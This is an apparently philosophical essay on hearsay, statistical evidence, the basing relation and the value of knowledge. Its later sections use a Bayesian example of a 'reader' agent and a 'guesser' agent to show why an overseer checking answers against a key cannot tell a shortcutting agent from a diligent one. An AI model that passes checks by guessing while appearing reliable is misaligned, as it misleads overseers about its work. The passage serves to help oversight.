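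So the experiments give little support to a general fear that jurors are gullible, but they don't establish Sevier's claim that jurors are "competent consumers of hearsay". A juror can discount hearsay and still give it too much weight. Suppose an eyewitness is right 80% of the time, and each person who passes the story on gets it right 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The story is then right 74% of the time after one retelling and about 65% of the time after three. Sevier's participants cut their rating almost in half over three retellings. Nobody can say whether that cut was too large or too small without knowing how reliable the shop's staff are.

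It seems odd that American courts restrict hearsay, which jurors already distrust, but freely admit eyewitness testimony, which jurors judge poorly. Jurors may misjudge other kinds of evidence too. Heller argues in *The cognitive psychology of circumstantial evidence* that jurors routinely undervalue circumstantial evidence such as DNA and fingerprints and overvalue eyewitnesses and confessions, although records of false convictions suggest that circumstantial evidence is usually more reliable.

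### A thousand spectators and 499 tickets

People sometimes reject evidence even when they know exactly how much it proves. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in 1977. A rodeo sells 499 tickets, but 1,000 spectators are in the seats, so 501 must have got in without paying. The organizer sues one of the 1,000 spectators for the price of a ticket and has no other evidence. The chance that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%.

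In an ordinary civil case, the organizer only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, so a 50.1% probability should be enough to win against each of the 1,000 spectators. The organizer would then collect 1,000 ticket prices, 499 of them from people who had already paid.

Most people think the organizer should lose, and not only because the margin is small. In experiments Gary Wells published in 1992, most people refused to hold a bus company liable for an accident when the evidence was its share of local traffic, even when they put the chance that its bus had caused the accident at about 80%. They were much more willing to hold it liable when a similarly reliable witness identified the bus.

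Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the difference through sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person probably wouldn't hold it if it were false. Suppose a guard testifies that she saw the spectator climb the fence. If he had bought a ticket, she probably wouldn't be saying so, and the court wouldn't believe that he had sneaked in. But a court that relied on the ticket count would probably believe he had sneaked in whether he had paid or not. Zhang and Li tested AI agents for much the same property by altering the data and asking the question again.

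Cohen's exact numbers pose a small problem for this account. If the spectator had paid, the rodeo would have sold 500 tickets, the chance that a given spectator hadn't paid would have been exactly 50%, and the claim would have failed. The problem doesn't arise with 300 tickets sold, because one more sale would only lower the chance from 70% to 69.9%.

DNA evidence also comes with a probability, yet courts convict on it. Sensitivity can explain why, because if someone else had left the blood at the scene, its DNA would almost certainly not have matched the defendant's.

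It is less clear why a court should want its beliefs to be sensitive. Some philosophers think knowledge requires sensitivity, so one answer is that a court should find people liable only if it knows they are. Enoch and colleagues reject this answer, arguing that nobody should accept more mistaken verdicts merely so that more of the correct ones count as knowledge. In the rodeo case, finding all 1,000 spectators liable would produce 499 wrong verdicts, and clearing them all would produce 501.

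Their own answer is about incentives. Someone at the gate who knows that courts rely on guards has a reason to buy a ticket, since people who pay are much less likely to lose in court. If courts rely on ticket counts and the person expects most of the crowd to sneak in, buying a ticket offers almost no protection. They would probably have to pay the organizer later anyway, so they may as well sneak in too. On this view, courts should refuse the ticket count because accepting it would weaken people's reason to pay at future rodeos, and sensitive evidence is valuable because a person can affect it by obeying the law. Refusing the count also gives the organizer a reason to issue ticket stubs next time, which is the kind of effect Nance has in mind.

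Michael Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015), objects that a sensitivity requirement would make every wrongful conviction the court's fault. If the court believes an innocent defendant is guilty, it holds that belief even though it is false, so the belief isn't sensitive. Yet courts sometimes handle the evidence correctly and still convict the wrong person, for instance because an honest witness with a clear view confused the defendant with a double nobody knew about.

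Because the definition includes the word "probably", Enoch and colleagues can reply that such a witness would probably not have accused an innocent man, even though she did this time. But then the result depends on which alternatives one imagines. If the double lives next door to the defendant and is often out at night, the witness might well have accused the defendant wrongly, and the court had no way of knowing that.

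The incentive argument works best when people know what evidence courts accept and can adjust their behavior, as someone buying a ticket can. It is weaker for an accident that nobody chose to cause.

### Admitting the evidence and weighing it

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wanted to abolish most exclusionary rules. In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), he argued that courts should hear all relevant evidence unless the delay, expense or distress it caused would outweigh its value. A judge can explain the weaknesses of evidence that might mislead a jury, but excluding it may remove the only proof of a true claim. Bentham still generally wanted the original speaker of a secondhand statement to appear in court where practical.

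The Civil Evidence Act 1995 ended the rule excluding hearsay from English civil cases. A party who plans to use hearsay should warn the other side, which can ask the court for permission to call the original speaker and cross-examine them. A party who gives no warning can still use the evidence, but the judge may give it less weight or order the party to pay costs.

The Act also lists what a judge should consider when weighing hearsay. If Ben repeated Ann's words in an English civil court, the judge would ask whether the party relying on his testimony could reasonably have called Ann, how soon after the crash she spoke, and whether she had a motive to mislead. The judge would also ask whether the report had passed through several people, and whether the party was using hearsay to keep the court from judging the evidence properly. These questions cover most of the reasons for exclusion, including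 Nance's. However, English civil courts rarely use juries, so the Act has not been a test of how jurors would manage without the rule.

*The Mystery of the Available Declarant* describes a similar proposal for the United States by Roger Park, a coauthor of two of the jury experiments. In civil cases, Park would admit hearsay that no exception covers if the party offering it gave notice. In criminal cases, he would keep the main features of the hearsay rule to protect defendants from "misuse of governmental power". This reason rests on distrust of prosecutors, so it applies however well jurors weigh evidence.

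Much of continental Europe goes further and lets judges weigh evidence freely. Courts there once followed fixed rules of proof, under which two good eyewitnesses might count as full proof but one did not. Modern German judges consider all the evidence and decide according to their own conviction. They must give written reasons, which a higher court can examine for gaps and errors of logic.

A German court could therefore listen to Ben, though appeal courts expect it to treat secondhand testimony with caution. But in criminal cases, if the proof of a fact rests on what someone perceived, the court must normally question that person instead of reading out a record of an earlier interview. A police transcript could not ordinarily replace Ann, even though Germany has no general rule against hearsay. German judges must also look for relevant evidence themselves and can summon Ann even if neither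 side wants her there, whereas American judges usually leave it to the parties to find her. This difference makes it hard to learn much about the hearsay rule by comparing German and American verdicts.

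## What makes a belief rest on one reason rather than another?

Two jurors can hear the same evidence and reach the same conclusion for different reasons. John Turri gives an example in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*. Miss Knowit and Miss Not both listen closely at Mr. Mansour's trial, so both have good reason to think that he is guilty. Both correctly conclude that he is, but Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious.

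### Having good reasons and using them

Philosophers describe the difference by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A claim is propositionally justified for a person if she has good reasons to believe it, whether or not she believes it. A belief is doxastically justified if she also holds it because of those reasons. The claim that Mansour is guilty is propositionally justified for both jurors, but only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified. Most philosophers think knowledge requires doxastic justification, so Miss Knowit knows that Mansour is guilty and Miss Not doesn't.

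The basing relation is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Having the right basis may not be enough for doxastic justification, as Turri shows with an example of two jurors. Miss Proper and Miss Improper both know that the defendant, Mansour, had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Miss Proper infers from these facts that he is guilty. Miss Improper does too, but only because her tea leaves told her that such facts make guilt very likely. Her belief rests on excellent evidence but isn't justified, because she uses the evidence badly. Turri compares her to a carpenter who has the finest tools and lumber but uses them badly.

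The basis of a belief is also different from what the person could say in its defense. If the judge asked Miss Not for her reasons, she could list the fingerprints and the threats. Under questioning, people sometimes discover good reasons they had never relied on, or get nervous and forget the ones they had. As Bondy and Carter explain in *Well-Founded Belief*, most philosophers now separate having a justified belief from being able to justify it, though in 1965 the philosopher Keith Lehrer defined the basis of a belief as the evidence a person would appeal to in justifying it.

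### Reasons as causes

The most common view is that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it. Turri argues for this in *Believing For a Reason* from the idea that reasons make a difference. If eyewitness testimony made no difference to whether a juror believed in Mansour's guilt, or how strongly, then it wasn't her reason. Something also has to explain why one reason made a difference and another did not. Turri describes a butcher who can judge the weight of meat by eye to within a pound. He sees a slab on a scale that reads 25 pounds, and it also looks like 25 pounds to him. If he bases his belief on only one of these, the obvious explanation is that only that one caused it.

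Ordinary people also seem more willing to say that a belief is based on a reason when that reason made a difference to it. Turri, in *Reasons and Basing in Commonsense Epistemology*, gave 305 American adults one of five short stories. In one, a juror decides that a defendant is innocent, and a grainy photograph seems to place the defendant a mile from the crime. Some participants read that the photograph made a difference to the juror's thinking, and others read that it made none. They then rated how much they agreed that her conclusion was partly based on the photograph. Across the stories, agreement averaged 5.78 out of 7 when the possible reason made a difference and 2.54 when it didn't.

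This supports the claim that reasons make a difference, but it doesn't rule out rival accounts. Participants who read that the photograph made no difference to Lauren's thinking may have assumed she didn't regard it as evidence at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a more detailed causal account, which Paul Moser published in 1989. On Moser's account, a reason must sustain the belief, as a rope holds up a hanging plant. The person must also associate the reason with the belief, which means that she was at some time directly aware that the reason supports it, and so would think of the reason if she considered her evidence. Miss Not may well associate the fingerprints with Mansour's guilt, but they don't sustain her belief.

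Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, objects that people often rely on evidence without noticing that it is evidence. Someone who learns from an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots relies on the textbook's reliability, but may realize this only later.

Forgotten reasons are another difficulty. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, so whatever taught them no longer sustains the belief. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) counts both what started a belief and what sustains it among its causes, which allows a belief to rest on a reason the person has forgotten.

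### Reasons that would have been causes

Marshall Swain weakened the causal requirement in 1981. On his counterfactual account, a belief can also rest on a reason that did not cause it but would have if its actual causes had been absent. In applying this test, we assume that the person still has both the belief and the other reason, and that her evidence otherwise changes no more than it must.

Turri objects that something can meet this condition without making any difference. In an imagined baseball game, Curt Schilling pitches brilliantly and the Red Sox win, while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. If Schilling hadn't pitched, Martinez would have, and the team would still have won, but Martinez did nothing to win this game.

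Joseph Tolliver raised a different problem. A student measures a pendulum as one meter long and calculates that it takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. Her belief about the time rests on her belief about the length. But if she had held both beliefs without measuring anything, she could have worked out the length from the time. So on Swain's account, her belief about the length also rests on her belief about the time, which is backwards. Swain could reply that the test shouldn't allow new reasoning, but he would have to explain why.

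### The person's own view of her reasons

On a doxastic account, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that it is a good reason to hold the belief. Tolliver's 1982 version adds a condition to handle the pendulum case. Roughly, if the person had only just come to accept the reason, it would have made her think the belief more likely to be true. Learning the length makes the student think her belief about the time is more likely to be true, but calculating the time doesn't make her more confident about the length, because she needed the length to calculate it.

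Some beliefs about reasons seem not to affect what a person's other beliefs rest on. Suppose Ezekiel believes, because his cult leader told him so, that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. His belief that he had eggs for breakfast surely still doesn't rest on his belief in God.

Turri's own counterexample is Martin, who is worn out after months of looking for an academic job. Martin believes that there is water under the surface of Mars and that the conditions for life are common throughout the universe, and he regards each as good evidence of life elsewhere. In his exhausted state, only the second belief influences him. On a simple doxastic account, his conclusion must rest on both beliefs, which seems wrong.

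A third objection is that young children believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence. In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter reply that children learn to ask and answer "why" questions very early, so they have a rough idea of what a good reason is.

Philosophers have also combined the causal and doxastic accounts. In a later paper, Korcz counts either an appropriate cause or an appropriate belief about the reason as enough. Ru Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* requires both. The reason must cause the belief, and must do so because the person believes that the reason supports it. This account gives the right answer about Martin, since the water on Mars didn't cause his conclusion.

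### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency that a thing has even when nothing triggers it, such as the fragility of a glass sitting safely on a shelf. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) summarizes the dispositional account, which says that a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lose the reason. If the whole case against Mansour were discredited, Miss Knowit would change her mind, while Miss Not would go on believing in his guilt as long as he looked suspicious.

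This is close to a causal account, but it concerns what the person would do next rather than how she came to believe. She may have formed the belief for one reason but would now drop it only if she lost a different one.

### McCain's three conditions

*The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* (McCain, 2011) defines basing by what would happen in an ideal experiment. The experimenter makes what McCain calls an intervention, a change to one factor that overrides whatever normally controls it and can affect the outcome only through that factor. For example, an experimenter could intervene on a juror's memory of the fingerprints by erasing it without upsetting her or making her suspicious of the police.

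The definition uses two kinds of cause, which McCain illustrates with a fire. Agent Smith plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device fails, but a short circuit in the wiring makes a spark that starts a fire.

A factor is a *direct cause* of an outcome if changing it would change the outcome while every other factor stays fixed at some setting, which need not be the real one. Smith's device is a direct cause of the fire because, if there had been no short circuit and no spark, there would have been a fire only if the device worked. The short circuit is not a direct cause, because it acts only through the spark. If we hold the spark fixed, as either present or absent, adding or removing the short circuit does not change whether there is a fire.

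A factor is an *actual cause* if it made a difference to what really happened. To test this, the experimenter must leave the other factors as they were, or move them only to settings that would not have changed the outcome. The short circuit, the spark and the oxygen were all actual causes of the fire. The device was not an actual cause, because the spark would have started the fire whether or not the device worked.

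On McCain's definition, a person's belief rests on a set of good reasons at a given time if it meets three conditions:

1. Each reason is a direct cause of the belief.
2. Each reason is an actual cause of the belief.
3. The reasons are enough by themselves. If the experimenter removed every other direct cause and left the reasons in place, the person would still believe.

Suppose Miss Knowit would believe in Mansour's guilt on any three of the four pieces of evidence, but not on two. Erasing the fingerprints alone wouldn't change her mind. But the experimenter is allowed to erase the motive first, because Miss Knowit would still believe without it, and erasing the fingerprints would then end her belief. The fingerprints are therefore both a direct and an actual cause of her belief. The same goes for the other three pieces. She would also believe on this evidence if Mansour had an honest face,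 so her belief meets all three conditions.

Miss Not's belief fails these tests, at least if the evidence wouldn't influence her no matter how Mansour looked. She would keep her belief without the evidence, and she would lose it if he had an honest face, despite still having all the evidence.

The third condition is stricter than Turri's account, which requires only that a reason be part of the belief's cause. Suppose the evidence and Mansour's looks together convince a juror, but neither would convince her alone. Turri would count the evidence among her reasons. McCain can agree that the evidence is part of her basis, but would deny that her belief rests on it in the way doxastic justification requires.

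Suppose a juror infers from the fingerprints that Mansour held the weapon, and from this that he used it. Because McCain's definition requires direct causes, it oddly implies that the juror's belief that he used the weapon rests on her belief that he held it, but not on the fingerprints. McCain replies that the juror's justification still depends on the fingerprints, because her belief that he held the weapon must itself have a good basis.

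Whether a cause counts as direct also depends on which factors the experimenter lists. If the list included every nerve signal between seeing and believing, nothing a person saw would be a direct cause of her belief. McCain avoids this by listing mainly mental states, such as beliefs, desires and perceptions.

### The spilled tea

A man unexpectedly sees Sylvia. Rattled, he drops his tea, which scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he saw Sylvia helped cause this belief, but it is plainly not his reason for holding it.

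This example, from Alvin Plantinga, is the best-known *deviant causal chain*, where a reason causes a belief, but not in the right way to be its basis. It refutes the simple view that a belief is based on any reason that causes it. Moser requires the reason to sustain the belief "in a nondeviant manner", but as McCain points out, that phrase names the problem without solving it.

McCain's own solution is that seeing Sylvia doesn't directly cause the man's belief that his leg is sore. Once the experimenter fixes whether the tea scalded his leg, whom he saw makes no difference to that belief. Ye's solution is that the man doesn't believe that seeing Sylvia is evidence of a sore leg.

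Turri uses dispositions instead. A glass that breaks when it falls shows its fragility. If a dinner guest catches a falling carafe because glass is fragile, the fragility helps explain why the carafe is still whole, but its staying whole doesn't show fragility. Turri argues that, similarly, a belief rests on a reason only if the way the reason causes the belief shows one of the person's habits of thought, such as trusting what people say or drawing a familiar kind of inference. The man has no habit of inferring pain from Sylvia's presence. Turri doesn't define what it is for an event to show a disposition, but relies on our ability to recognize it in cases like these.

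McCain and Turri disagree about cases where the causal chain goes wrong inside the brain. In one of Turri's examples, Wilt believes that his lettuce has wilted, and a random neural fault makes this belief cause another, that the Patriots will win twelve games. No other mental state comes between the two beliefs, so the first causes the second as directly as one mental state can cause another, yet the wilted lettuce is not Wilt's reason for believing that the Patriots will win twelve games.

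McCain considers a person in whom a similar fault causes good reasons to produce the belief they support, and concludes that the belief rests on those reasons. On Turri's account it doesn't, because the fault isn't a habit of thought. Turri's answer seems better, because a random fault might just as easily have caused the same reasons to produce an unrelated belief about football.

Doxastic accounts handle the tea example easily but have a similar problem. In an example from Ram Neta, a dying philosopher named Roderick learns that his one achievement, the solution to a famous puzzle, was a failure. He thinks that this failure would show his life to be worthless. He falls into despair, which makes him believe that his life was worthless. He has the reason, the conclusion and the belief that one supports the other, but he never draws the inference. Bondy and Carter respond by tightening the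 account so that Roderick would have to believe that his belief in the failure supports his belief that his life was worthless, and he hasn't made that connection.

### The superstitious lawyer

In Plantinga's case, something causes a belief without being its basis. A case Lehrer published in 1971 is supposed to show that a belief can also be based on a reason that doesn't cause it.

A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that he committed the first seven, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards, and a tarot reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves this, and he recognizes that the argument is good. But the murders were so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants the killer of all eight victims to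 have been found. The argument alone could never overcome that wish, so he keeps believing that his client is innocent of the eighth murder only because of his faith in the cards.

Lehrer thinks that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. If so, and if knowledge requires a good basis, his belief must rest on the argument, since the cards are worthless as evidence. But the argument neither causes nor sustains his belief, so a belief can rest on a reason without being caused by it.

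Goldman replies that the lawyer does not know. If the lawyer really believes "solely as a result of the cards", Goldman finds it intuitively wrong to credit him with knowledge or even a justified belief. Turri agrees, but admits he has found no way to argue for this without assuming what is in dispute.

Korcz reports that Robert Audi argued that the lawyer's belief in his client's innocence is true only by luck. The lawyer would have believed his client guilty if the cards had indicated guilt, and he would have believed him innocent even if that had been false. He would also have accepted other falsehoods about the crime if the cards had pointed to them.

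Korcz answers that Lehrer could change the story so that the cards are perfectly reliable and the lawyer knows it. This removes the luck but also weakens the case against causal accounts, because the cards would then give the lawyer a good reason for his belief. His knowing that the client is innocent would no longer show that his belief rests on the argument.

Swain meant his account to allow the lawyer's belief in his client's innocence to rest on the argument. His test is to suppose that the cards are gone but the lawyer still holds that belief. He could do so only if his wish to see the client guilty were gone too, and without that wish the argument would cause his belief. The test is ingenious, but it works only because it removes the wish, the only thing that kept the argument from convincing him.

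Bondy and Carter defend the lawyer in another way. They argue that he infers his client's innocence from the evidence, and that inferring a conclusion from premises one believes is enough to base it on them. In a simpler case they also offer, brain scientists have tampered with a lawyer so that evidence about her client can't affect what she believes about his guilt. She reasons skillfully from good evidence to his innocence, and fully accepts that the evidence supports her belief. Bondy and Carter think her belief is doxastically justified. They don't insist that the original lawyer knows his client is innocent, since he could easily have drawn a different card.

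Their argument depends on whether someone can infer a conclusion from evidence that has no effect on her believing it. A person can follow a proof of something she already believes, and see that every step is valid, without the proof becoming her reason for believing it. The lawyer seems to have done only this. Like Miss Not, he has good evidence but believes for another reason, though he has thought harder about the evidence than she has.

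### The five-legged table

A table has four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. The corner legs could hold it up alone, and so could the middle one. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, which means that an outcome has more than one sufficient cause.

Beliefs can have two sufficient causes too. Suppose a juror, Miss Both, is convinced by the evidence and also by Mansour's suspicious looks, and either would have been enough. We can't find out what her belief rests on by asking whether she would still hold it without one of these reasons, because the other would sustain it. That test implies that her belief rests on neither, which can't be right. The simple dispositional account has the same problem, because Miss Both isn't disposed to give up her belief if she loses only one of the reasons.

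McCain's definition gives a better answer. The experimenter may first remove Mansour's suspicious looks, since she would still believe without them. Removing the evidence then ends her belief. The evidence is also enough by itself, so her belief rests on it, even though a bad reason would have led her to the same belief. McCain welcomes this result because wishful thinking and other bad influences probably affect many ordinary beliefs, and few would be justified if any such influence disqualified them.

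It is harder to tell a second cause from a backup. Suppose the table's middle leg is slightly too short to reach the floor. It holds nothing up, but it would catch the table if the corner legs gave way. Someone who only removed legs and checked whether the table still stood would get the same results as with a full-length middle leg.

Miss Not could be like this table. Perhaps his looks convinced her, but the evidence would have done so if he had looked honest. She would then hold the belief in exactly the same circumstances as Miss Both. To tell them apart, one has to examine what happens between the reason and the belief, just as one could check whether the middle leg bears any weight. McCain notes that the theory of interventions has tools for such cases, but doesn't work through one.

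### What an investigator would look for

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a juror's belief in Mansour's guilt rests on the fingerprints. What to look for depends on which account the investigator accepts.

| Account | What the investigator would try to find out |
|---|---|
| Causal (Moser) | Do the fingerprints keep her belief in place, and has she ever seen that they support it? |
| Counterfactual (Swain) | If they didn't cause her belief, would they have done so had its actual causes been absent and she had believed anyway? |
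| Doxastic (Tolliver) | Does she think the fingerprints are evidence of his guilt? |
| Dispositional | Would she revise her belief if she lost the fingerprint evidence? |
| Interventionist (McCain) | Do the fingerprints make a difference once any redundant causes are out of the way, and would her good reasons be enough without the bad ones? |

An investigator who accepts the doxastic account can begin by asking the juror what she thinks of the evidence, since the account concerns her opinion of it. Asking would not settle the matter on a causal account, because Miss Not might sincerely say that the fingerprints prove his guilt even if they did not cause her belief.

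Testing for causes requires changing something. Nobody can erase a juror's memory of the fingerprints, but researchers can show one group of mock jurors a trial with the fingerprint evidence and another group the same trial without it. They can then measure the evidence's effect on the group, but they can't tell which jurors relied on it.

The investigator could tell a single juror that the laboratory had mixed up its samples and see whether she changes her mind. This tests her disposition to revise, but it isn't a clean intervention, because the news might also make her distrust the eyewitnesses. If she doesn't change her mind, she may have other sufficient reasons, so the investigator would need to remove those too, in different combinations.

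Swain's test is the hardest to carry out because the investigator would have to remove the causes of a person's belief without removing the belief.

Even a full set of such experiments might not distinguish a reason the juror used from one she had only as a backup. The investigator would also need to know how she reached her conclusion, such as whether she had already made up her mind when the fingerprint expert testified. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, since a belief first based on Mansour's face could later come to rest on his fingerprints.

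## Does the basis matter once the answer is known to be right?

Miss Knowit and Miss Not both correctly believe that Mansour is guilty, but only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified. To someone who already knows that Mansour is guilty, it isn't obvious that Miss Knowit's belief is worth more than Miss Not's. The same doubt applies to an AI's answer once an overseer has checked it against an answer key.

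### The road to Larissa

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates points out that a true belief about the road to Larissa, a Greek city, will get a traveler there just as well as knowledge will. Plato answers that knowledge is tied down in a way that mere true belief isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives an example. If the road at first seems to lead the wrong way, a traveler who merely believes it is the right one may lose confidence, while one who knows will keep going. This advantage no longer matters once both travelers have arrived.

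The modern debate mostly concerns reliabilism, the view that knowledge is, roughly, true belief that a reliable process produced. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski objects that if an espresso tastes good, it makes no difference whether the machine that made it usually makes good espresso. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
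2. If a belief is true, the reliability of the process that produced it doesn't make it more valuable.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than a true belief from an unreliable process.

Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. The second step depends on the further assumption of veritism, the view that true belief is all that matters in inquiry. The problem arises for reliabilism and for any other view on which what knowledge adds to true belief is valuable only as a means to truth. It therefore applies to anyone who cares about the basis of an answer only because good bases tend to produce right answers.

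Brown (2012), in *The Utility of Knowledge*, attributes the effect to what the chooser knows. Someone choosing between two cups of coffee, who knows only that one came from a reliable machine and the other from an unreliable one, will prefer the first. If they then learn that both cups taste equally good, they no longer have a reason to prefer either, because the machine was only a clue to the taste. Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, concludes that knowledge is no better than true belief, and that people who think it is better have confused expected value with actual value.

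J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis think the swamping argument proves too much. If reliability adds nothing to a true belief, then by the same reasoning it adds nothing to a false one, since the truth it was supposed to lead to is missing. Every belief is either true or false, so justification would never add value to a belief. Brown's account suggests that reliability is still valuable to people who don't yet know whether the belief is true. That makes a good basis valuable in most of life, but not in the sceptic's case, where the answer is already known to be right.

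### The second fork

Goldman and Olsson reply that a good source makes other true beliefs more likely. Two drivers are heading for Larissa, and each relies on a navigation system at two forks in the road. One system is reliable and the other isn't. Both give the right direction at the first fork, the unreliable one by chance, so both drivers have a true belief about it. The driver with the reliable system is still better off, because she is more likely to get the right direction at the second fork.

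This reply does not dispute the second step of the swamping argument. The belief about the first fork may be worth no more for having come from a good system, but the driver's whole situation is worth more because it includes a source that will probably be right again.

The advantage depends on four conditions, which Goldman and Olsson think normally hold:

- the same kind of question will come up again;
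- the method will still be available when it does;
- the person will use it again;
- it will still be reliable.

In the example of the nightly software tests, the manager will ask the same question tomorrow, the log will still be there, and an agent that read it last night will probably read it again. If the manager is about to shut the agent down and never run the tests again, the sceptic is right that the basis for the agent's last answer doesn't matter.

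Olsson's later paper, *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (2009), calls the extra value "indicator value". A good medical test result is good news because it indicates health, even though it doesn't make the patient healthy. In Olsson's example, a traveler faces three junctions, and a local man points out the correct road at the first and offers to come along. A friend then tells the traveler that the man was only guessing. The traveler would be foolish to ignore the warning, even though the first direction was right. If the man's guesses are no better than coin flips, he has a one in four chance of getting both remaining junctions right.

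### The reader and the guesser

The warning is useful because the traveler can't learn much about the guide from one correct direction. He could learn more from a longer run of them, and we can calculate how much more.

Two imaginary agents answer questions about a company's records. One, the reader, opens the relevant record every time and is right 99% of the time in both typical and unusual cases. The other, the guesser, never opens a record and answers with whatever is usually true. It is right 90% of the time in typical cases but only 10% in unusual ones. An overseer has one of these agents and thinks it is equally likely to be either. The overseer can check the agent's answers against a key but can't see how the agent produced them.

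A right answer in a typical case is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely to come from the reader as from the guesser. By Bayes' rule, each such answer multiplies the odds that the overseer has the reader by 1.1. After ten right answers in a row the odds are 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 72%. The agent's expected accuracy on an unusual case is then

0.72 × 0.99 + 0.28 × 0.10 ≈ 0.74.

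An overseer who has seen an agent get ten out of ten answers right should still expect it to fail about a quarter of the time when something unusual happens.

| What the overseer has seen | Chance that it is the reader | Expected accuracy on a typical case | Expected accuracy on an unusual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 94.5% | 54.5% |
| 10 right answers in typical cases | 72.2% | 96.5% | 74.2% |
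| 30 right answers in typical cases | 94.6% | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| The agent opening the record | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The agent answering without opening it | 0% | 90% | 10% |

Seeing once whether the agent opened the record would settle the matter. The overseer would learn more from that than from thirty answers they already know are right.

A right answer in an unusual case is 9.9 times as likely to come from the reader, so it provides about as much evidence as 24 right answers in typical cases. An overseer who can't see the agent's steps could deliberately ask about unusual cases, if they can recognize them and know the answers.

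The result also depends on the guesser being slightly worse than the reader in typical cases. If the guesser were also right 99% of the time in those cases, right answers to them wouldn't help the overseer tell which of the two it had. After a thousand such answers, the chance that it had the reader would still be 50%, and the expected accuracy on an unusual case would still be 54.5%. Such a guesser is the most dangerous kind, because its record in typical cases doesn't show that it does badly in unusual ones.

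The example favors looking at the basis, because each agent always behaves the same way and, unlike some real agents, uses every record it opens.

### Objections to the reply

Joachim Horvath argues that the comparison behind the reply is false. Suppose a woman knows by sight that it is raining. If she had instead got the same true belief from an unreliable informant, she would still have good eyes and would presumably use them next time, so her chances of forming true beliefs in the future would hardly change.

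Horvath has a good objection to a claim about what would have happened to this woman. But an overseer's problem is that it doesn't know what kind of agent it is dealing with. Knowing the source of one answer helps with this problem to the extent that the agent has stable habits. If an agent tossed a coin each night to decide whether to open the log, knowing that it opened the log last night wouldn't help predict whether it will open it tonight.

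Another objection is that a reliable method only needs to be available, even if it isn't used. A driver who guesses correctly at the first fork while a good navigation system sits in the glove compartment also has a true belief and a reliable method within reach. Olsson replies that having the method isn't enough, since people tend to repeat what they have done before. The agent that could have opened the log but didn't is like this driver, since the log won't improve its next answer unless the agent reads it.

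Critics also point out that a reliable source is just as good a sign for the future even if it happens to be wrong this time. Olsson partly disagrees, because a driver whose system has just sent her down a dead end may stop using it. Olsson also thinks that a true belief has value beyond what it indicates, so the reply doesn't make a well-sourced mistake as good as a well-sourced truth.

Brown finds a more serious limit by treating the value of a piece of news as the amount by which it raises the expected number of true beliefs. In symbols, the value of learning X is

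u(X) = Σᵢ [p(Vᵢ | X) − p(Vᵢ)],

where Vᵢ means that belief number i is true. If a person has only one belief, learning that it is true already brings the expected number to one, the maximum, so learning that it is also reliable adds nothing. With two beliefs, reliability can add something. Brown compares two exam students who both got the first question right, one by a sound method and one, for all the examiner knows, by a lucky guess. The examiner should expect more of the first student on the second question.

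The example of the reader and the guesser shows how much knowing an answer's source can add to knowing that it is right. Suppose the overseer asks one typical question and one unusual question. If the overseer learns that the answer to the typical question is right, the expected number of right answers is about 1.57. Learning also that this answer came from the record raises the expected number to 1.99. But if the overseer learns that both answers are right, the number is 2 whatever their source.

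So the reply works for each answer separately but not for all of them together. Brown illustrates this with Dee and Dum, who held exactly the same beliefs all their lives, all of them true. Dee formed hers by an impeccable method, while Dum's came from something like an astrologer and were right by incredible luck. Both are now dead, so Dee's method can't improve any further beliefs, and veritism implies that neither had the better life as far as believing goes. Brown expects many people to feel that Dee did.

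Anyone who trusts that feeling has to value a good basis for its own sake. Goldman and Olsson offer a second account that might explain it. People first value money for what it buys, then come to value having it even when they never spend it. They also rate a good deed higher when it comes from a good motive, although they presumably came to value good motives because those lead to good deeds. In the same way, people may have first valued reliable ways of forming beliefs for the true beliefs they produce, then come to value them for their own sake.

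This doesn't happen to every useful thing. Aspirin reliably cures headaches, but nobody thinks the relief is better when it comes from aspirin than when the headache goes away by itself. Goldman and Olsson need a reason to think that reliable belief is more like a good motive than like aspirin, and they admit that the idea lacks rigorous empirical support. Even if they are right about the psychology, that would only explain why people prefer Dee's life. Someone who learned that their preference was a habit left over from cases where the future mattered might reasonably give it up.

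Other philosophers say that Dum lacks credit for being right. Wayne Riggs compares Maude, who won an Olympic gold medal, with Martin, who found one while walking in the woods. The medals are equally gold, but only Maude deserves admiration for having hers. This seems right about Maude, and perhaps about Dee. It is less clear why credit should matter to a manager who only wants to know whether last night's tests passed.

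### The oncologist and the schoolteacher

Dee and Dum kept their beliefs to themselves. But when people pass on information, others may fault them for having a poor basis for it, even if it is true. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey wrote the best-known examples, which support two different conclusions.

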